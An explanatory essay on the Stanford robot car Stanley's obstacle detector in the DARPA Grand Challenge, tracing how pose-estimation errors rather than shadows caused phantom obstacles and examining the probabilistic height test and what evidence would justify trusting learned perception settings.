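# Stanley's Obstacle Detector, Shadows, and the Safety Case for Learned Perception in Driving

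## The desert races, Stanley and the terms needed

Stanley was a driverless car that Stanford University built from a diesel Volkswagen Touareg. On 8 October 2005 it won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for unmanned vehicles through the Mojave Desert, and a $2 million prize. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised the race. Congress had set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles should run without a crew by 2015, and DARPA hoped a public race would speed up their development.

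During development, Stanley's obstacle detector kept reporting obstacles on good road. The team eliminated nearly all of these reports with a new statistical test, using an algorithm to choose its settings from recordings of a person driving. The engineers described the fault as a problem with the car's estimate of its own tilt, but popular accounts turned the episode into a story about shadows. Stanford Magazine's *Drivers Not Wanted* (2006), for example, opens with roboticists in the desert trying to get a car to tell a shadow from a cactus. Because the case is small and the team documented it well, it is useful for examining what would justify trust in a learned correction to a perception system, the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into a description of its surroundings.

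### Two races

In both races, a vehicle had to cover a desert course in under ten hours without anyone on board or outside help, and the fastest won the prize. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of GPS coordinates, corridor widths and speed limits, so no vehicle had to work out which way to go. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006), the team's main technical account of the car, describes the remaining task as mostly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at speed.

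The first race, on 13 March 2004, ran 142 miles from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. Fifteen vehicles were on the start list, but the race report *0403 DARPA Grand Challenge* counts only 13 that set off. None finished, so nobody won the $1 million prize. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went farthest, travelling 7.4 miles before it got stuck on a bank of earth. The others stopped because of mechanical and software problems.

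For the second race, 195 teams applied. DARPA (2006), in its report to Congress, describes how it narrowed the field through videos, site visits and a week of qualifying runs at a California speedway, where Stanley was the only vehicle to clear all 50 gates in every run. Twenty-three vehicles started the 132-mile loop from Primm, which ended with Beer Bottle Pass, a steep, narrow descent beside a sheer drop. Five finished. Stanley averaged 19.1 mph, just ahead of Carnegie Mellon's two entries at 18.6 and 18.2 mph and a Louisiana team's at 17.5. The fifth finisher, a huge truck named TerraMax, stopped overnight in the desert and finished the next day. By DARPA's count, all but one of the 23 went further than the best vehicle of 2004.

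Thrun and colleagues give Stanley's time as 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds. DARPA's report has 8 seconds instead of 58, which looks like a dropped digit.

Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory did not enter a vehicle in the 2004 race, according to Stanford Magazine, and the university's racing team formed only that July. The team then used the 2004 course as a test track. On 1 December 2004 Stanley drove its first 8.5 miles without human help, further than any vehicle had got in the race, although this was a test run with a convoy of students behind. In July 2005 it attempted the whole course apart from the public roads. The team's technical paper, which DARPA reprints, reports six failures on that run, each bad enough to have ended a real race.

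### Stanley's sensors and what the software did with them

A lidar is a sensor that measures distance with its own laser light (Stanley's engineers wrote "laser range finder"). Stanley had five on its roof, all pointing forward and tilted down at slightly different angles. Each sweep of one laser gave 181 distances, half a degree apart, and the software received 75 sweeps a second from each laser, or about 68,000 measurements a second in total. A single sweep traces a line across the ground ahead, and as the car moves forward, successive lines build up a three-dimensional cloud of points. The lasers measured out to about 25 m, and the software could use the map it made from these measurements to find obstacles out to about 22 m.

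A colour camera on the same rack covered the ground further out, often to 70 m. It produced a picture, with no distances in it. The two kinds of sensor also depend on light in different ways. A lidar brings its own, so a cast shadow, meaning ground where something blocks the sun, makes little difference to the distance it measures. In a camera image the same dirt comes out darker in the shade than in the sun. (Lidar engineers also use "shadow" for the area hidden from the laser behind an object. That is a separate matter, and "shadow" alone will mean the ordinary kind.)

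Stanley also carried radar that could detect large objects up to 200 m away. The team left it off for the race because its driver software had repeatedly stalled a computer during qualifying and large obstacles seemed unlikely on the fast stretches.

The remaining sensors, which measured the car itself, were a GPS receiver, a GPS compass, wheel sensors, and an inertial unit containing accelerometers and gyroscopes. The software combined their readings 100 times a second to estimate the car's pose, which is its position and orientation, including pitch (nose up or down) and roll (leaning to one side). It used an unscented Kalman filter, a standard method for merging noisy measurements into one running estimate.

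Obstacle detection, like navigation, depends on the vehicle's estimated pose. A laser reading is only a distance along a beam. To turn it into a point on the ground, the software needs the beam's direction at that instant, which it calculates from the pose. If the estimated pitch is wrong, the software places the point at the wrong height.

From there the data went through roughly these steps:

1. The software placed each laser point in a common coordinate frame, using the estimated pose.
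2. It sorted the points into a grid laid over the ground and marked each cell as obstacle, drivable or unknown. In the simplest version of the rule, a cell became an obstacle if two nearby points in it differed in height by more than a fixed amount.
3. A separate program took a patch of ground that the laser map showed as clear, usually 10 to 20 m ahead, looked up its colours in the camera image, and searched the rest of the image for more ground like it. This gave a second, longer map.
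4. Ten times a second, a path planner compared possible paths to the left and right of a precomputed line. It penalised paths that ran over obstacles, left the corridor or strayed from the middle of the road.
5. One controller turned the chosen path into steering commands, and another worked the throttle and brake.

Stanley used the laser map to steer and the camera map only to adjust its speed. If the camera map showed no drivable corridor out to 40 m, Stanley slowed to 25 mph, because at that speed a car covers about 11 m a second, so 22 m of laser map gives it two seconds to react. At 35 mph, the speed the team thought it would need to reach, the same 22 m gives 1.4 seconds, while 70 m gives 4.5.

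Two other modules could limit the car's speed, one for steep or rough ground and one for faults such as a lost GPS signal, and the car always followed the lowest limit.

*Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain* (Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues, 2006) states flatly that Stanley could not have driven fast enough to win without its camera. Thrun and colleagues more cautiously estimate that a Stanley limited to 25 mph would have finished in about 7 hours and 5 minutes, "possibly" behind Sandstorm. The cautious version seems right, since DARPA puts Sandstorm, the runner-up, about 11 minutes behind Stanley, which means the two would have nearly tied.

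Stanley's data ran in one direction, from sensors to wheels, so if a false obstacle got into the laser map, the planner treated it like any other obstacle. The planner also counted unknown cells as drivable, so that the car would not swerve around puddles, which tend to reflect the laser away. That made sense on a desert road, but an object that returned no laser reading would not have counted as an obstacle.

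### Two ways of being wrong

An obstacle detector can make two kinds of error. A phantom obstacle is drivable ground that the system reports as an obstacle. A missed obstacle is a real one that the system reports as drivable or does not report at all. A phantom obstacle can make a car swerve, as Stanley did on an empty lake bed during the 2005 race, while a missed boulder could have wrecked it.

Many detectors come down to a threshold, a number that a measurement has to exceed before the system reacts. Stanley's height threshold was the vertical difference between nearby laser points above which the ground counted as an obstacle, and the team's reported baseline was 15 cm. Here is what happens when someone moves it, using four invented patches of desert:

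| Patch of ground | Measured height difference | Threshold at 15 cm | Threshold at 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat road, measured well | 4 cm | Drivable | Drivable |
| Flat road, measured badly | 18 cm | Phantom obstacle | Drivable |
| Low rock | 16 cm | Obstacle | Missed obstacle |
| Fence post | 60 cm | Obstacle | Obstacle |

Raising the threshold to 20 cm removes the phantom obstacle but makes the system miss the rock. A threshold of 17 cm is worse than both the original and 20 cm, because the phantom remains and the system still misses the rock. No threshold gets all four patches right, because the badly measured road appears taller than the rock. To do better, the system needs either better measurements or a way to tell which ones are unreliable.

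The term "false positive" can confuse readers of the original papers because the Stanford team used it in what seem to be opposite senses. In their section on the lasers, Thrun and colleagues count a false positive, or phantom, when the software marks as an obstacle some ground that a human driver had just driven over. In their section on the camera, a table compares the rates at which two learning methods detect *drivable* terrain, and also lists false positives. "Positive" there seems to mean "drivable", which would make a false positive a missed obstacle. A reader who applies the laser definition to this table will mistake a figure about hitting things for one about needless swerving. The terms "phantom" and "missed" avoid this confusion.

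Engineers can set the threshold and any other numbers in the rule by hand, or they can collect examples labelled with the right answers and have an algorithm search for the values that do best on them. Values found this way are learned settings. The engineers still write the form of the rule, and only its numbers come from data. When a neural network learns to recognise obstacles from raw images, data determines far more of how it works.

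### Where a system is meant to work, and the case for trusting it

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, including the roads, weather, light and speeds. Stanley's was narrow. It drove on mostly unpaved desert tracks, inside a corridor 3 to 30 m wide that DARPA had marked out in advance, under speed limits of 5 to 50 mph. DARPA had closed the surrounding area to the teams for more than two months. There was no traffic, and when Stanley caught up with the leading vehicle, officials stopped that vehicle so that Stanley could drive round it. The race lasted from about sunrise to early afternoon on a single October day, so Stanley met only a small sample of the light a car meets in a year. Thrun and colleagues acknowledge that Stanley could not navigate in traffic and that its software could not tell tall grass from rocks. Its win is good evidence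 that it could drive on similar desert roads, but very little evidence about how it would perform on a wet city street at dusk.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each one. A race between empty cars in a closed desert hardly needed a safety case, but Stanley's might have begun with the claim that the car can drive this kind of course at race speed without hitting anything. That claim would rest on three smaller ones: that the lasers detect any dangerous obstacle by the time it is 22 m away, that the car can stop or steer around it within that distance at 25 mph, and that the car slows to 25 mph whenever the camera cannot find clear road further out. Drives past obstacles of known size could support the first of these, and brake tests could support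 the second. The team did track the average distance between failures that forced a human driver to step in. It rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying event had no such failure. That is encouraging for a 132-mile race, but the measure covers the whole car, so it cannot show which of the smaller claims would fail first on a different road.

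Suppose that a detector keeps producing phantoms, that engineers have an algorithm choose new settings for it, and that the phantoms disappear from the test recordings. The car will certainly drive more smoothly, but it is harder to tell whether it is safer. In the table above, raising the threshold from 15 to 20 cm removed the phantom but also made the detector miss a rock. Test recordings can reveal a miss like that only if they contain the rock and someone has labelled it correctly. They also come only from the places and light in which somebody happened to drive, so they contain only the kinds of failure that the car has already encountered. It is hard to say what further evidence would be enough to rely on the new settings despite these gaps.

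## What stopped the vehicles in 2004, and where the shadow story came from

In the most common version of Stanley's story, shadows had stopped many of the vehicles in the 2004 race, Stanley had the same trouble a year later, and learning from a human driver cured it. If that were true, the learned settings would have fixed a widespread failure that the whole field already knew about. The claim about 2004 is the easiest part to check, because DARPA issued short notes on how the vehicles' runs ended. Engadget's *Grand Challenge Hijinks* (2004) reprinted several of them the next day. Nagle (2004), in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem*, listed all 15 entries for his own team, which was building a rival vehicle, and quoted DARPA on many of them. Route Fifty's *Robot racers* printed DARPA's summary for the six that went furthest. Put together, they give this:

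| Entry | Miles | How its run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sandstorm (Carnegie Mellon's Red Team) | 7.4 | Slid off the edge of a hairpin and stuck on a berm (a bank of earth); its front tyres caught fire |
| SciAutonics II | 6.7 | Drove into an embankment and stuck |
| Digital Auto Drive (Team DAD) | 6.0 | Paused to let a tow truck pass, then hung up on a football-sized rock |
| Golem Group | 5.2 | Throttle trouble on a steep hill |
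| Team Caltech | 1.3 | Left the course through a fence and could not get back |
| TerraMax | 1.2 | Backed away from bushes several times, then could not go on |
| SciAutonics I | 0.75 | Left the route and failed to find it again in 90 minutes |
| CIMAR | 0.4 | Ran into wire, which wrapped around it |
| ENSCO | Start area | Flipped over and leaked fuel |
| CajunBot | Start area | Brushed a wall on the way out |
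| Virginia Tech | Start area | Brakes locked |
| Axion Racing | Start area | Circled the wrong way |
| Palos Verdes High School | Start area | Hit a concrete obstacle |
| TerraHawk | None | Withdrew |
| Blue Team | None | Withdrew |

The table does not list shadows as the reason any vehicle stopped. Other reports from the time disagree about some details. Associated Press (2004) reported that a Louisiana team's six-wheeled robot got tangled in barbed wire, which seems to confuse CajunBot with CIMAR. In Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA’s Grand Challenge, but look how far they’ve come*, Red Whittaker, the leader of the Red Team, says Virginia Tech travelled about half a mile. But the Associated Press's list of causes (stuck brakes, broken axles, rollovers and faulty satellite navigation) does not include shadows either.

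DARPA's notes usually describe what a vehicle did but seldom why its software did it. Caltech's car "veered off course", SciAutonics I left its route, and Axion's vehicle went in circles. Roadside observers could not have seen the sensor data behind these failures. Finding it requires going through the vehicle's logs, as Carnegie Mellon's engineers did for Sandstorm.

### What Sandstorm's logs showed

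Sandstorm, a converted Humvee, drove for 25 minutes at an average of more than 15 mph. It followed a detailed route that a computer and 14 human editors had drawn inside DARPA's corridor during the last hours before the start. As it drove, the onboard software could shift this route sideways, within limits, to avoid whatever the lasers detected. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2004), in *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain*, describe six incidents:

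| Time into run | Incident | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 8:43 | Hit a fence post | Lasers detected it; the path planner did not steer around it |
| 9:02 | Hit a second fence post | Same |
| 10:36 | Stopped for about 5 seconds | Probably a stray signal from the emergency-stop radio |
| 10:57 | Hit a third fence post | Same as the first two |
| 23:22 | Hit a boulder | Lasers detected it; the planned corridor left no room to avoid it |
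| 25:11 | Ran off the hairpin | Software discarded usable laser data and followed GPS |

The fence posts stood beside gates. One gate was about 3.6 m wide, which left Sandstorm, at about 2.25 m wide, well under a metre to spare on each side. The lasers detected the fence correctly, but the planner was designed for trails with raised or rough edges running alongside the vehicle. It therefore treated an obstacle as if it lay wherever the current laser scan crossed the path. This works tolerably for a long bank of earth, but for a single post it put the bend in the path too far ahead, beyond the post. The control loop that moved the path was also so heavily damped that it hardly reacted. The engineers had known about this weakness before the race. Sandstorm pushed against the third post, which had been reinforced, for almost two minutes before it gave way.

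Sandstorm hit the boulder for a different reason. The editors' route ran about a metre left of the middle of the road there, and the corridor in which the software could adjust it narrowed to one metre. Sandstorm had been following the road along the corridor's right-hand limit. As that limit moved left, it forced the vehicle off the good ground and into the boulder. Urmson and colleagues conclude that the onboard system would have avoided the boulder if the limits had been looser.

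Two minutes later Sandstorm came to the hairpin. The planned route consisted of straight segments, so its direction changed abruptly at the bend, which triggered a filter that the engineers had written to discard unreliable laser data. The logs show that the software had classified the terrain reasonably well from the discarded data. Without the lasers, Sandstorm followed GPS. Three errors of roughly equal size together put the vehicle 1.5 to 2 m left of the road's centre: the GPS measurement of the route was off towards the inside of the bend, the straight segments cut the corner, and so did the steering algorithm. The left wheels dropped over the edge. The vehicle spun its wheels for 400 seconds, melting the front tyres, until the crew in the chase vehicle shut it down.

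The same filters had another problem that happened to do no harm. Sandstorm had rolled over before the race, and the team had replaced its long-range laser with a spare that scanned 15 times a second. The engineers had designed the filters for 20. As a result, the software discarded laser data several more times when Sandstorm accelerated to high speed, but always on easy ground. A hand-written rule can fail even if nobody edits it, because the hardware it depends on has changed.

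Urmson and colleagues thought they would not have needed the filters if their software had built a map from many scans instead of working from one scan line at a time. Stanley's software did build such a map.

Several people had explained Sandstorm's run differently. Jay Gowdy, a technical adviser to the Red Team, told Route Fifty that the vehicle had broken off its front fender and its sensors with it, leaving only GPS. But Gowdy also co-wrote the later technical analysis, which includes an image of the laser measurements at the hairpin, so at least some of the sensors were still working. Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge* reported that the Red Team and the builders of the SciAutonics II buggy, which had wedged itself into the mountainside at about the same time, both suspected the way their vehicles relied on GPS. That explanation was closer to the truth,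 since Urmson and colleagues agree that Sandstorm would probably not have failed with perfect GPS, though they judge that the error was small enough for the onboard software to have corrected.

In an analysis he called quick and preliminary, Nagle concluded that line scanners would not solve the problem. He wrote that Sandstorm had the fanciest single-line laser scanner ever built and still crashed into a very clear obstacle, a fence. But the logs showed that the scanner had detected the fence, and Stanley won the following year with five line scanners.

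### The nearest thing to a false alarm

Of the 2004 vehicles, TerraMax, a truck that went on to finish the 2005 race, seems the most likely to have been stopped by phantom obstacles. According to DARPA's note, it sensed some bushes near the road several times, "backed up and corrected itself", and at mile 1.2 could not go further. In a shorter summary, DARPA wrote that it veered off course and lost track of its route.

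Qi Chen, Ümit Özgüner and Keith Redmill, who worked on the vehicle at Ohio State University, found a more specific cause in its log. The blogger jjwiseman (2004), in *TerraMax*, quotes their explanation from the magazine IEEE Intelligent Systems. The truck's communication network had malfunctioned, so the software that combined the sensor readings stopped updating its map. The last map showed a bush in front of the truck, and the planner kept using that map, so the truck would not drive forward. The sensors may well have been right about the bush when they detected it. Because old data stopped TerraMax, a better method for telling bushes, boulders and shadows apart would not have helped.

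Sandstorm's engineers did know of one way a laser system could report obstacles that weren't there, but it depended on the shape of the ground, not on light. For the qualifying event, they had added a simple stopping module. It sorted the laser hits from a single pair of scans into a grid and treated any cell with more than a set number of hits as an obstacle. If such a cell lay close to the path, the module stopped the vehicle. It worked reliably on the flat, confined qualifying course, but Urmson and colleagues note that it would also have classified gently sloping hills as obstacles, so the team removed it for the race.

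### Cameras in a low sun

If any vehicle had trouble with shadows in 2004, it was probably Team DAD's, which relied entirely on cameras. It travelled the third-longest distance of any entry. Popular Science (2004) describes how David and Bruce Hall mounted two video cameras on a Toyota Tundra pickup and built a three-dimensional map of the ground from their images. Sixty times a second, the software generated up to 100 possible paths and rated each one by how flat it was, how close it stayed to DARPA's course and how large the obstacles on it were. The software avoided bushes as if they were boulders, because it did not try to recognise objects.

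A stereo system of this kind finds depth by matching the same detail in two images and measuring how far its position shifts between them. A shadow on flat ground need not look like an obstacle, because the system can place its edge at ground level, and the edge may even help by giving the software a detail to match. Problems are more likely where the shade is so dark, or the sunlit ground so bright, that no detail is left to match. Shadows could therefore have caused problems for a camera-only vehicle, but not inevitably.

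No account of DAD's last moments mentions a shadow. Bruce Hall told Scientific American that the truck came to a fork in the road and headed for the middle, where a rock lodged under a front wheel. According to Popular Science, the computer then failed to apply enough throttle to climb over the rock, because the team had not set a feedback loop properly. Nagle guessed that DAD's system got its depth from the vehicle's own motion, and so had no data after the pause for the tow truck, but a pair of cameras can measure depth without moving. By the 2005 race the Halls had built a spinning lidar with 64 lasers. PBS's profile of the team attributes its exit from that race at 26 miles to a failed mounting for the lidar. Inferring from the change to lidar that the cameras had disappointed the Halls would be a guess, and blaming shadows would be a further guess.

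Too much sunlight did cause one documented problem in 2004. Sandstorm carried stereo cameras as well as lasers, and when the engineers reviewed the recorded images, they found that the vehicle had spent much of the early race heading east into the rising sun. Glare, bad exposure and reflections inside the protective dome had made much of the imagery useless for standard stereo methods. Urmson and colleagues do not blame any of the six incidents on these image problems.

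Shadows could still have caused some of the failures. A low sun throws long shadows across a desert track, and DARPA's notes do not explain why Caltech's car or SciAutonics I left the route. The individual teams' technical papers might report such a case. But one or two cases would not be "many", and the recorded causes for the vehicles that got furthest are quite different.

### How shadows entered the story

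The earliest press reports on Stanley's false alarms did not mention shadows. In *Turning the Car Keys Over to the Car*, which Newsweek published just after the race, Levy (2005) described Stanley swerving towards the brush to avoid an obstacle that was not there. Sebastian Thrun, the head of the Stanford team, told him that the false-positive rate had fallen from 12 percent to 1 in 50,000. *Robo-Race Winner Got Smart* (2005), quoting the San Jose Mercury News, explained the 12 percent as the share of objects ahead that Stanley wrongly classified as big enough to swerve around.

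Three magazine articles from early 2006 mention shadows. In its January issue, Popular Mechanics reported that Stanley at first mistook "shadows and other harmless features" for obstacles, and that this caused the 12 percent rate. It gave the rate after learning as 0.00002 percent, or 1 in 5 million. That is a hundred times too low, and looks like the fraction 0.00002 (1 in 50,000) with "percent" added by mistake. The article attributed the whole problem to the program that interpreted the laser map.

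The shadow and the cactus in Stanford Magazine are probably a figure of speech, since the scene is set in southwestern Nevada and the cactus is a saguaro, which grows further south in the Sonoran Desert. The same article's list of what went wrong in the 2004 race includes locked brakes, a wall, some wire and a car driving in circles, but no shadows.

In *Say Hello to Stanley*, in the January 2006 issue of Wired, Joshua Davis wrote that one of the 2004 vehicles "veered off the road to avoid a shadow." He did not name the vehicle, and none of DARPA's notes matches the description. He may have meant Caltech's car or SciAutonics I, and heard about the shadow from somebody in the field. The story could also come from a remark by Tom Strat, DARPA's deputy programme manager for the race, who told CNN in 2004 that some vehicles were "scared of their own shadow, hallucinating obstacles when they weren't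 there". Strat was using an idiom for nervousness, which a reader could easily have taken literally. The published accounts don't show whether that happened.

Davis is imprecise about some other details. He gives the 2005 speed limits as 5 to 25 mph, while Thrun and colleagues give 5 to 50, and he turns TerraMax's bushes into "enormous boulders". But he also gives essentially the engineers' explanation of Stanley's false alarms. He writes that small bumps rattled the sensors and the computer swerved away from an imagined boulder, and that after the learning it treated the bouncing as mere turbulence. In the next sentence he adds that Stanley started to ignore shadows. Later retellings kept the shadow explanation, which is doubtful but more memorable, and left out the true cause.

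The strongest version of the shadow story appears in Stanley's entry in a volunteer-edited online encyclopedia. According to the entry, the logs of human driving made the car better at detecting shadows, which had caused many of the failures in 2004. The entry cites the Popular Mechanics article for this, but that article doesn't mention shadows in 2004. Its only remark about the causes is that the Stanford team, studying the race, noticed that GPS alone could not handle all the off-road hazards. An editor seems to have combined a statement about Stanley with a general impression of the earlier race, and the citation makes the claim look better supported than it is.

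### Why shade does not change a laser's height reading

The claim in Popular Mechanics is also hard to square with how a lidar works. The sensor sends out a pulse of light and times its return. If the pulse takes a time *t* and light travels at speed *c*, the distance is *r* = *ct*/2. For a laser mounted at height *H* above level ground, with its beam pointing down at an angle *α* below the horizontal, the height of the point it hits is

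*z* = *H* − *r* sin *α*

Shade changes how much sunlight the ground reflects, but a lidar measures distance by timing its own pulse, which travels just as far to a shaded patch as to a sunny one. Sunlight does reach the detector as background noise, so bright sun is, if anything, slightly harder for a lidar than shade.

In an invented example, suppose the laser is 2 m above the ground and its beam meets flat road 20 m away, so that sin *α* is 0.1 and the formula gives a height of zero. To reach Stanley's 15 cm height threshold, the edge of a shadow would have to change the measured distance by 1.5 m. The pulse would have to return 10 billionths of a second early or late on a round trip of about 133 billionths, and a shadow could not cause that. An error of less than half a degree in the assumed angle of the beam would change the height by the same amount, and Thrun and colleagues trace their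 12.6 percent rate to small errors in the car's estimated pose.

Stanley's camera software did have to handle shadows, and the team wrote a separate rule for them by hand. But Stanley steered by its lasers, and in the race a shadow that fooled the camera would only have made the car slow down. Mike Montemerlo, who led the software work, described a steering error instead, telling Popular Mechanics that about every 20 miles Stanley "would see an obstacle that wasn't there and drive into the bushes".

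## How the height test produced phantom obstacles

The obstacles that sent Stanley into the bushes came from a very simple rule. The software marked a grid cell as an obstacle if it found two nearby laser points there whose heights, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂, differed by more than the height threshold *δ*:

|*Z*₁ − *Z*₂| > *δ*

Thrun and colleagues report results for a height threshold of *δ* = 15 cm. A cell counted as drivable if it had at least one reading but no pair of neighbouring points whose heights differed by more than *δ*, and as unknown if it had no readings. Because the rule compares neighbouring points, a road could climb steadily without triggering it, whereas Sandstorm's engineers removed a stopping module because it reacted to gentle hills.

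The path planner treated unknown cells as drivable, partly because of puddles and partly because gaps in the map were common. At 25 m, neighbouring beams of one laser hit the ground about 22 cm apart, and at 25 mph the car moves 15 cm between one sweep and the next. If the planner had treated every gap as an obstacle, it would have swerved around patches of road that the lasers had missed. But a hole or a sheer drop may also return no reading, in which case the planner would treat it as drivable too. To avoid these, Stanley had to rely on DARPA's corridor and on the software that kept it near the middle of the road.

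A less obvious weakness of the rule is that a single bad pair of readings is enough to mark a cell as an obstacle. Ten readings make 45 pairs, so more data, which would normally help, makes a phantom obstacle more likely.

### How half a degree becomes an obstacle

If the car's estimated pitch is wrong by a small amount *ε*, measured in radians, a point at distance *r* ends up too high or too low by about

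*r* × *ε*

An angular error of half a degree (0.0087 radians) changes the measured height of a point 25 m away by about 22 cm. If the laser is 2 m above the ground, the same error moves the point less than 2 cm forwards or backwards, so the point usually stays in the right cell but at the wrong height.

| Distance to the ground point | Height error from a 0.5° pitch error | Pitch error that produces 15 cm |
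|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 9 cm | 0.86° |
| 22 m | 19 cm | 0.39° |
| 25 m | 22 cm | 0.34° |
| 30 m | 26 cm | 0.29° |

The rule compares two points, so one misplaced point cannot produce an obstacle by itself. But Stanley's lasers often scanned the same ground twice. One of the five scanners would measure a patch 25 m away, and a moment later another scanner, aimed closer to the car, would measure it again. The car also pitched on bumps, which swept the beams back over ground they had already covered. Suppose the patch at 25 m is flat, and the software's pitch estimate is half a degree off during the first scan and correct during the second. The first scan gives the patch a height of 22 cm, and the second gives it a height of zero. The difference exceeds 15 cm, so the software marks an obstacle on an empty road.

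If the estimate had been wrong by the same half degree in both scans, at the same distance, the two errors would have cancelled. Even with one scan at 25 m and the other at 10 m, the difference would have been 13 cm, just under the threshold. So a constant error does little harm, and phantom obstacles come from errors that change between scans. Sandstorm's software was much less exposed to this problem because it worked from one scan line at a time, whereas Stanley's combined many scans into a map.

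Roll errors matter less on the road directly ahead, because the height error they cause grows with a point's distance to the side. For a point 5 m to the left, half a degree of roll changes the measured height by only about 4 cm.

An error in the pose affects a whole sweep, so it makes a strip of ground across the road appear too high or too low, rather than a single point. Thrun and colleagues show a case in which the car pitched, the lasers scanned some of the ground twice, and the fixed rule produced a phantom obstacle big enough to force Stanley off the road. They found that pose errors smaller than 0.5° could cause this.

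On the team's labelled test data, the fixed rule marked 12.6% of known drivable area as obstacle. "Known drivable" means that a person had driven over the ground, so these were almost certainly phantoms. The figure is a share of area, although some newspaper readers in 2005 were told it was a share of objects. On a strip of road 2 m wide and 22 m long, it amounts to about 5.5 of the 44 square metres. The phantoms came in clumps, so much of the road would have been clear and some of it completely blocked.

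Stavens and Thrun (2012), in *A Self-Supervised Terrain Roughness Estimator for Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, report a larger effect, with half-degree errors causing height errors of more than 50 cm. This is hard to explain geometrically, because a single half-degree error would cause a 50 cm height error only at about 57 m, more than twice the range of Stanley's lasers. They may have meant two opposite half-degree errors, which would add up to 52 cm at 30 m.

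Thrun and colleagues say that a better pose estimation system would have avoided errors of this size, but such systems cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, too much for the project. Software could instead have aligned the scans with each other. A standard method called iterative closest point treats mismatches between overlapping scans as errors and shifts the scans until they match. Stavens and Thrun say it suits this kind of driving badly because the readings far ahead of the car are sparse and different lasers rarely hit exactly the same ground, so the method has few true matches. They thought it impossible to recover an accurate three-dimensional model from such data.

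The team could also have used only the laser aimed closest to the car, where angle errors matter least, but Stanley would have lost the range it needed to drive fast. Stavens and Thrun later used race data to compare that laser with all five together for predicting rough ground. They found that the closest laser was not strictly better. It had the least noise, but its sparser readings made some small obstacles harder to detect.

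### Why the time between scans matters

The engineers found a solution by looking at cells they knew were flat. For each one, they plotted the measured height difference against the time between the two scans. Some of the differences were enormous, but readings taken close together in time mostly agreed, and the disagreement grew as the interval lengthened.

This fits the way the car's pose estimate drifted as small errors accumulated. Two readings taken a hundredth of a second apart share almost the same pose error, which nearly cancels when the software subtracts one height from the other. After a second the error has had time to change, so less of it cancels.

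Stanley's software represented this drift with a first-order Markov model, meaning one in which the next value depends only on the present one. In its simplest form, the error *e* at each step is the previous error plus a small random change *w*:

*e*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ + *w*ₜ

The variances of independent random changes add, so *n* steps that each have variance *q* have a total variance of *nq*. Thrun and colleagues therefore treat the height difference between two readings as normally distributed, with a variance that grows in proportion to the time between them. The typical size of the error is the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, so it doubles when the time between readings quadruples.

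Stavens and Thrun instead say that the error itself grows linearly with time. A hypothetical standard deviation of 5 cm after 0.1 seconds would reach 20 cm after 1.6 seconds under square-root growth, but after only 0.4 seconds under linear growth. Random jitter in the pose would produce square-root growth and steady drift would produce linear growth, and a real car probably has some of both. In their own later method, Stavens and Thrun let a learning algorithm choose the power of time that worked best.

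Neither pattern could continue indefinitely, because GPS and the other sensors keep correcting the estimate. But at 25 mph the car crosses its whole 22 m laser map in two seconds, so only the short run matters.

### The probabilistic test

With a model of the error, the software could replace the fixed rule with one that accounted for how reliable each pair of readings was. It estimated the probability that the true height difference, rather than the measured one, exceeded 15 cm, and marked an obstacle only when that probability was high enough.

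Suppose the lasers measure a step of 25 cm, the threshold is 15 cm, and the test requires 95% confidence. If the two readings were close together in time and the standard deviation is 5 cm, the step is two standard deviations above the threshold. The probability that the true step exceeds 15 cm is then about 98%, so the software flags the cell. If the readings were further apart and the standard deviation is 20 cm, the step is only half a standard deviation above the threshold. The probability falls to about 69%, so the software does not flag the cell, although the fixed rule would have flagged it in both cases.

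The table extends this example. Its second and third columns give the chance that a single pair of readings on perfectly flat ground would set off each rule.

| Standard deviation | Flat ground flagged by the fixed rule | Flat ground flagged by the probabilistic test | Smallest measured step the test flags | Chance that a measured 25 cm step really exceeds 15 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.3% | Under 0.001% | 23 cm | 98% |
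| 10 cm | 13% | 0.2% | 31 cm | 84% |
| 20 cm | 45% | 2% | 48 cm | 71% |

In effect, the test raises the height threshold whenever the readings are unreliable. That removes most of the phantoms, but if the 25 cm step is a real rock and the standard deviation is 20 cm, the software misses it. A badly measured stretch of road could produce the same two readings.

How often this would happen depends on whether a real rock also produces pairs of readings that are close together in time. Usually it should. As the car approaches a rock with a steep face, a beam that was hitting the ground just in front of it reaches the foot of the face, and then climbs it. For a laser 2 m up and a car at 25 mph, the beam that meets the ground at 25 m takes about 0.28 seconds to climb 25 cm. The beam that meets the ground at 10 m takes about 0.11 seconds. Using the invented 5 cm after a tenth of a second and the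 square-root version of the drift, the far beam reaches a probability of only 88% and the near one 97%. So the test would miss the rock at 25 m and detect it at 10 m, when the car has less than a second left before it gets there. (A neighbouring beam in the same sweep might reveal the rock sooner by hitting bare ground right beside it, if the software counts the two points as nearby.)

This makes the probabilistic test a much better compromise than raising the threshold to 48 cm for every pair. The test delays detection of some real obstacles and misses a few, mostly low ones with few readings. A tall fence post would exceed even the strictest threshold in the table.

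Thrun, Montemerlo and Aron (2006), in *Probabilistic Terrain Analysis For High-Speed Desert Driving*, say that the method could "accommodate severe errors in sensing" and identify obstacles with nearly 100% accuracy at up to 35 mph. A single accuracy figure is not very informative here, because if one cell in a thousand holds an obstacle, a detector that never reports anything is right 99.9% of the time. Safety depends on the share of real obstacles that the test missed and how far away it found the others.

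### A puzzle in the published formula

The journal article gives the test in a form that seems to work backwards. It has the software mark an obstacle when

*p*(|*Z*₁ − *Z*₂| > *δ*) > *α*

where *α* is a "confidence threshold", for example 0.05. Read literally, this means that a 5% chance of a step higher than 15 cm is enough to make an obstacle.

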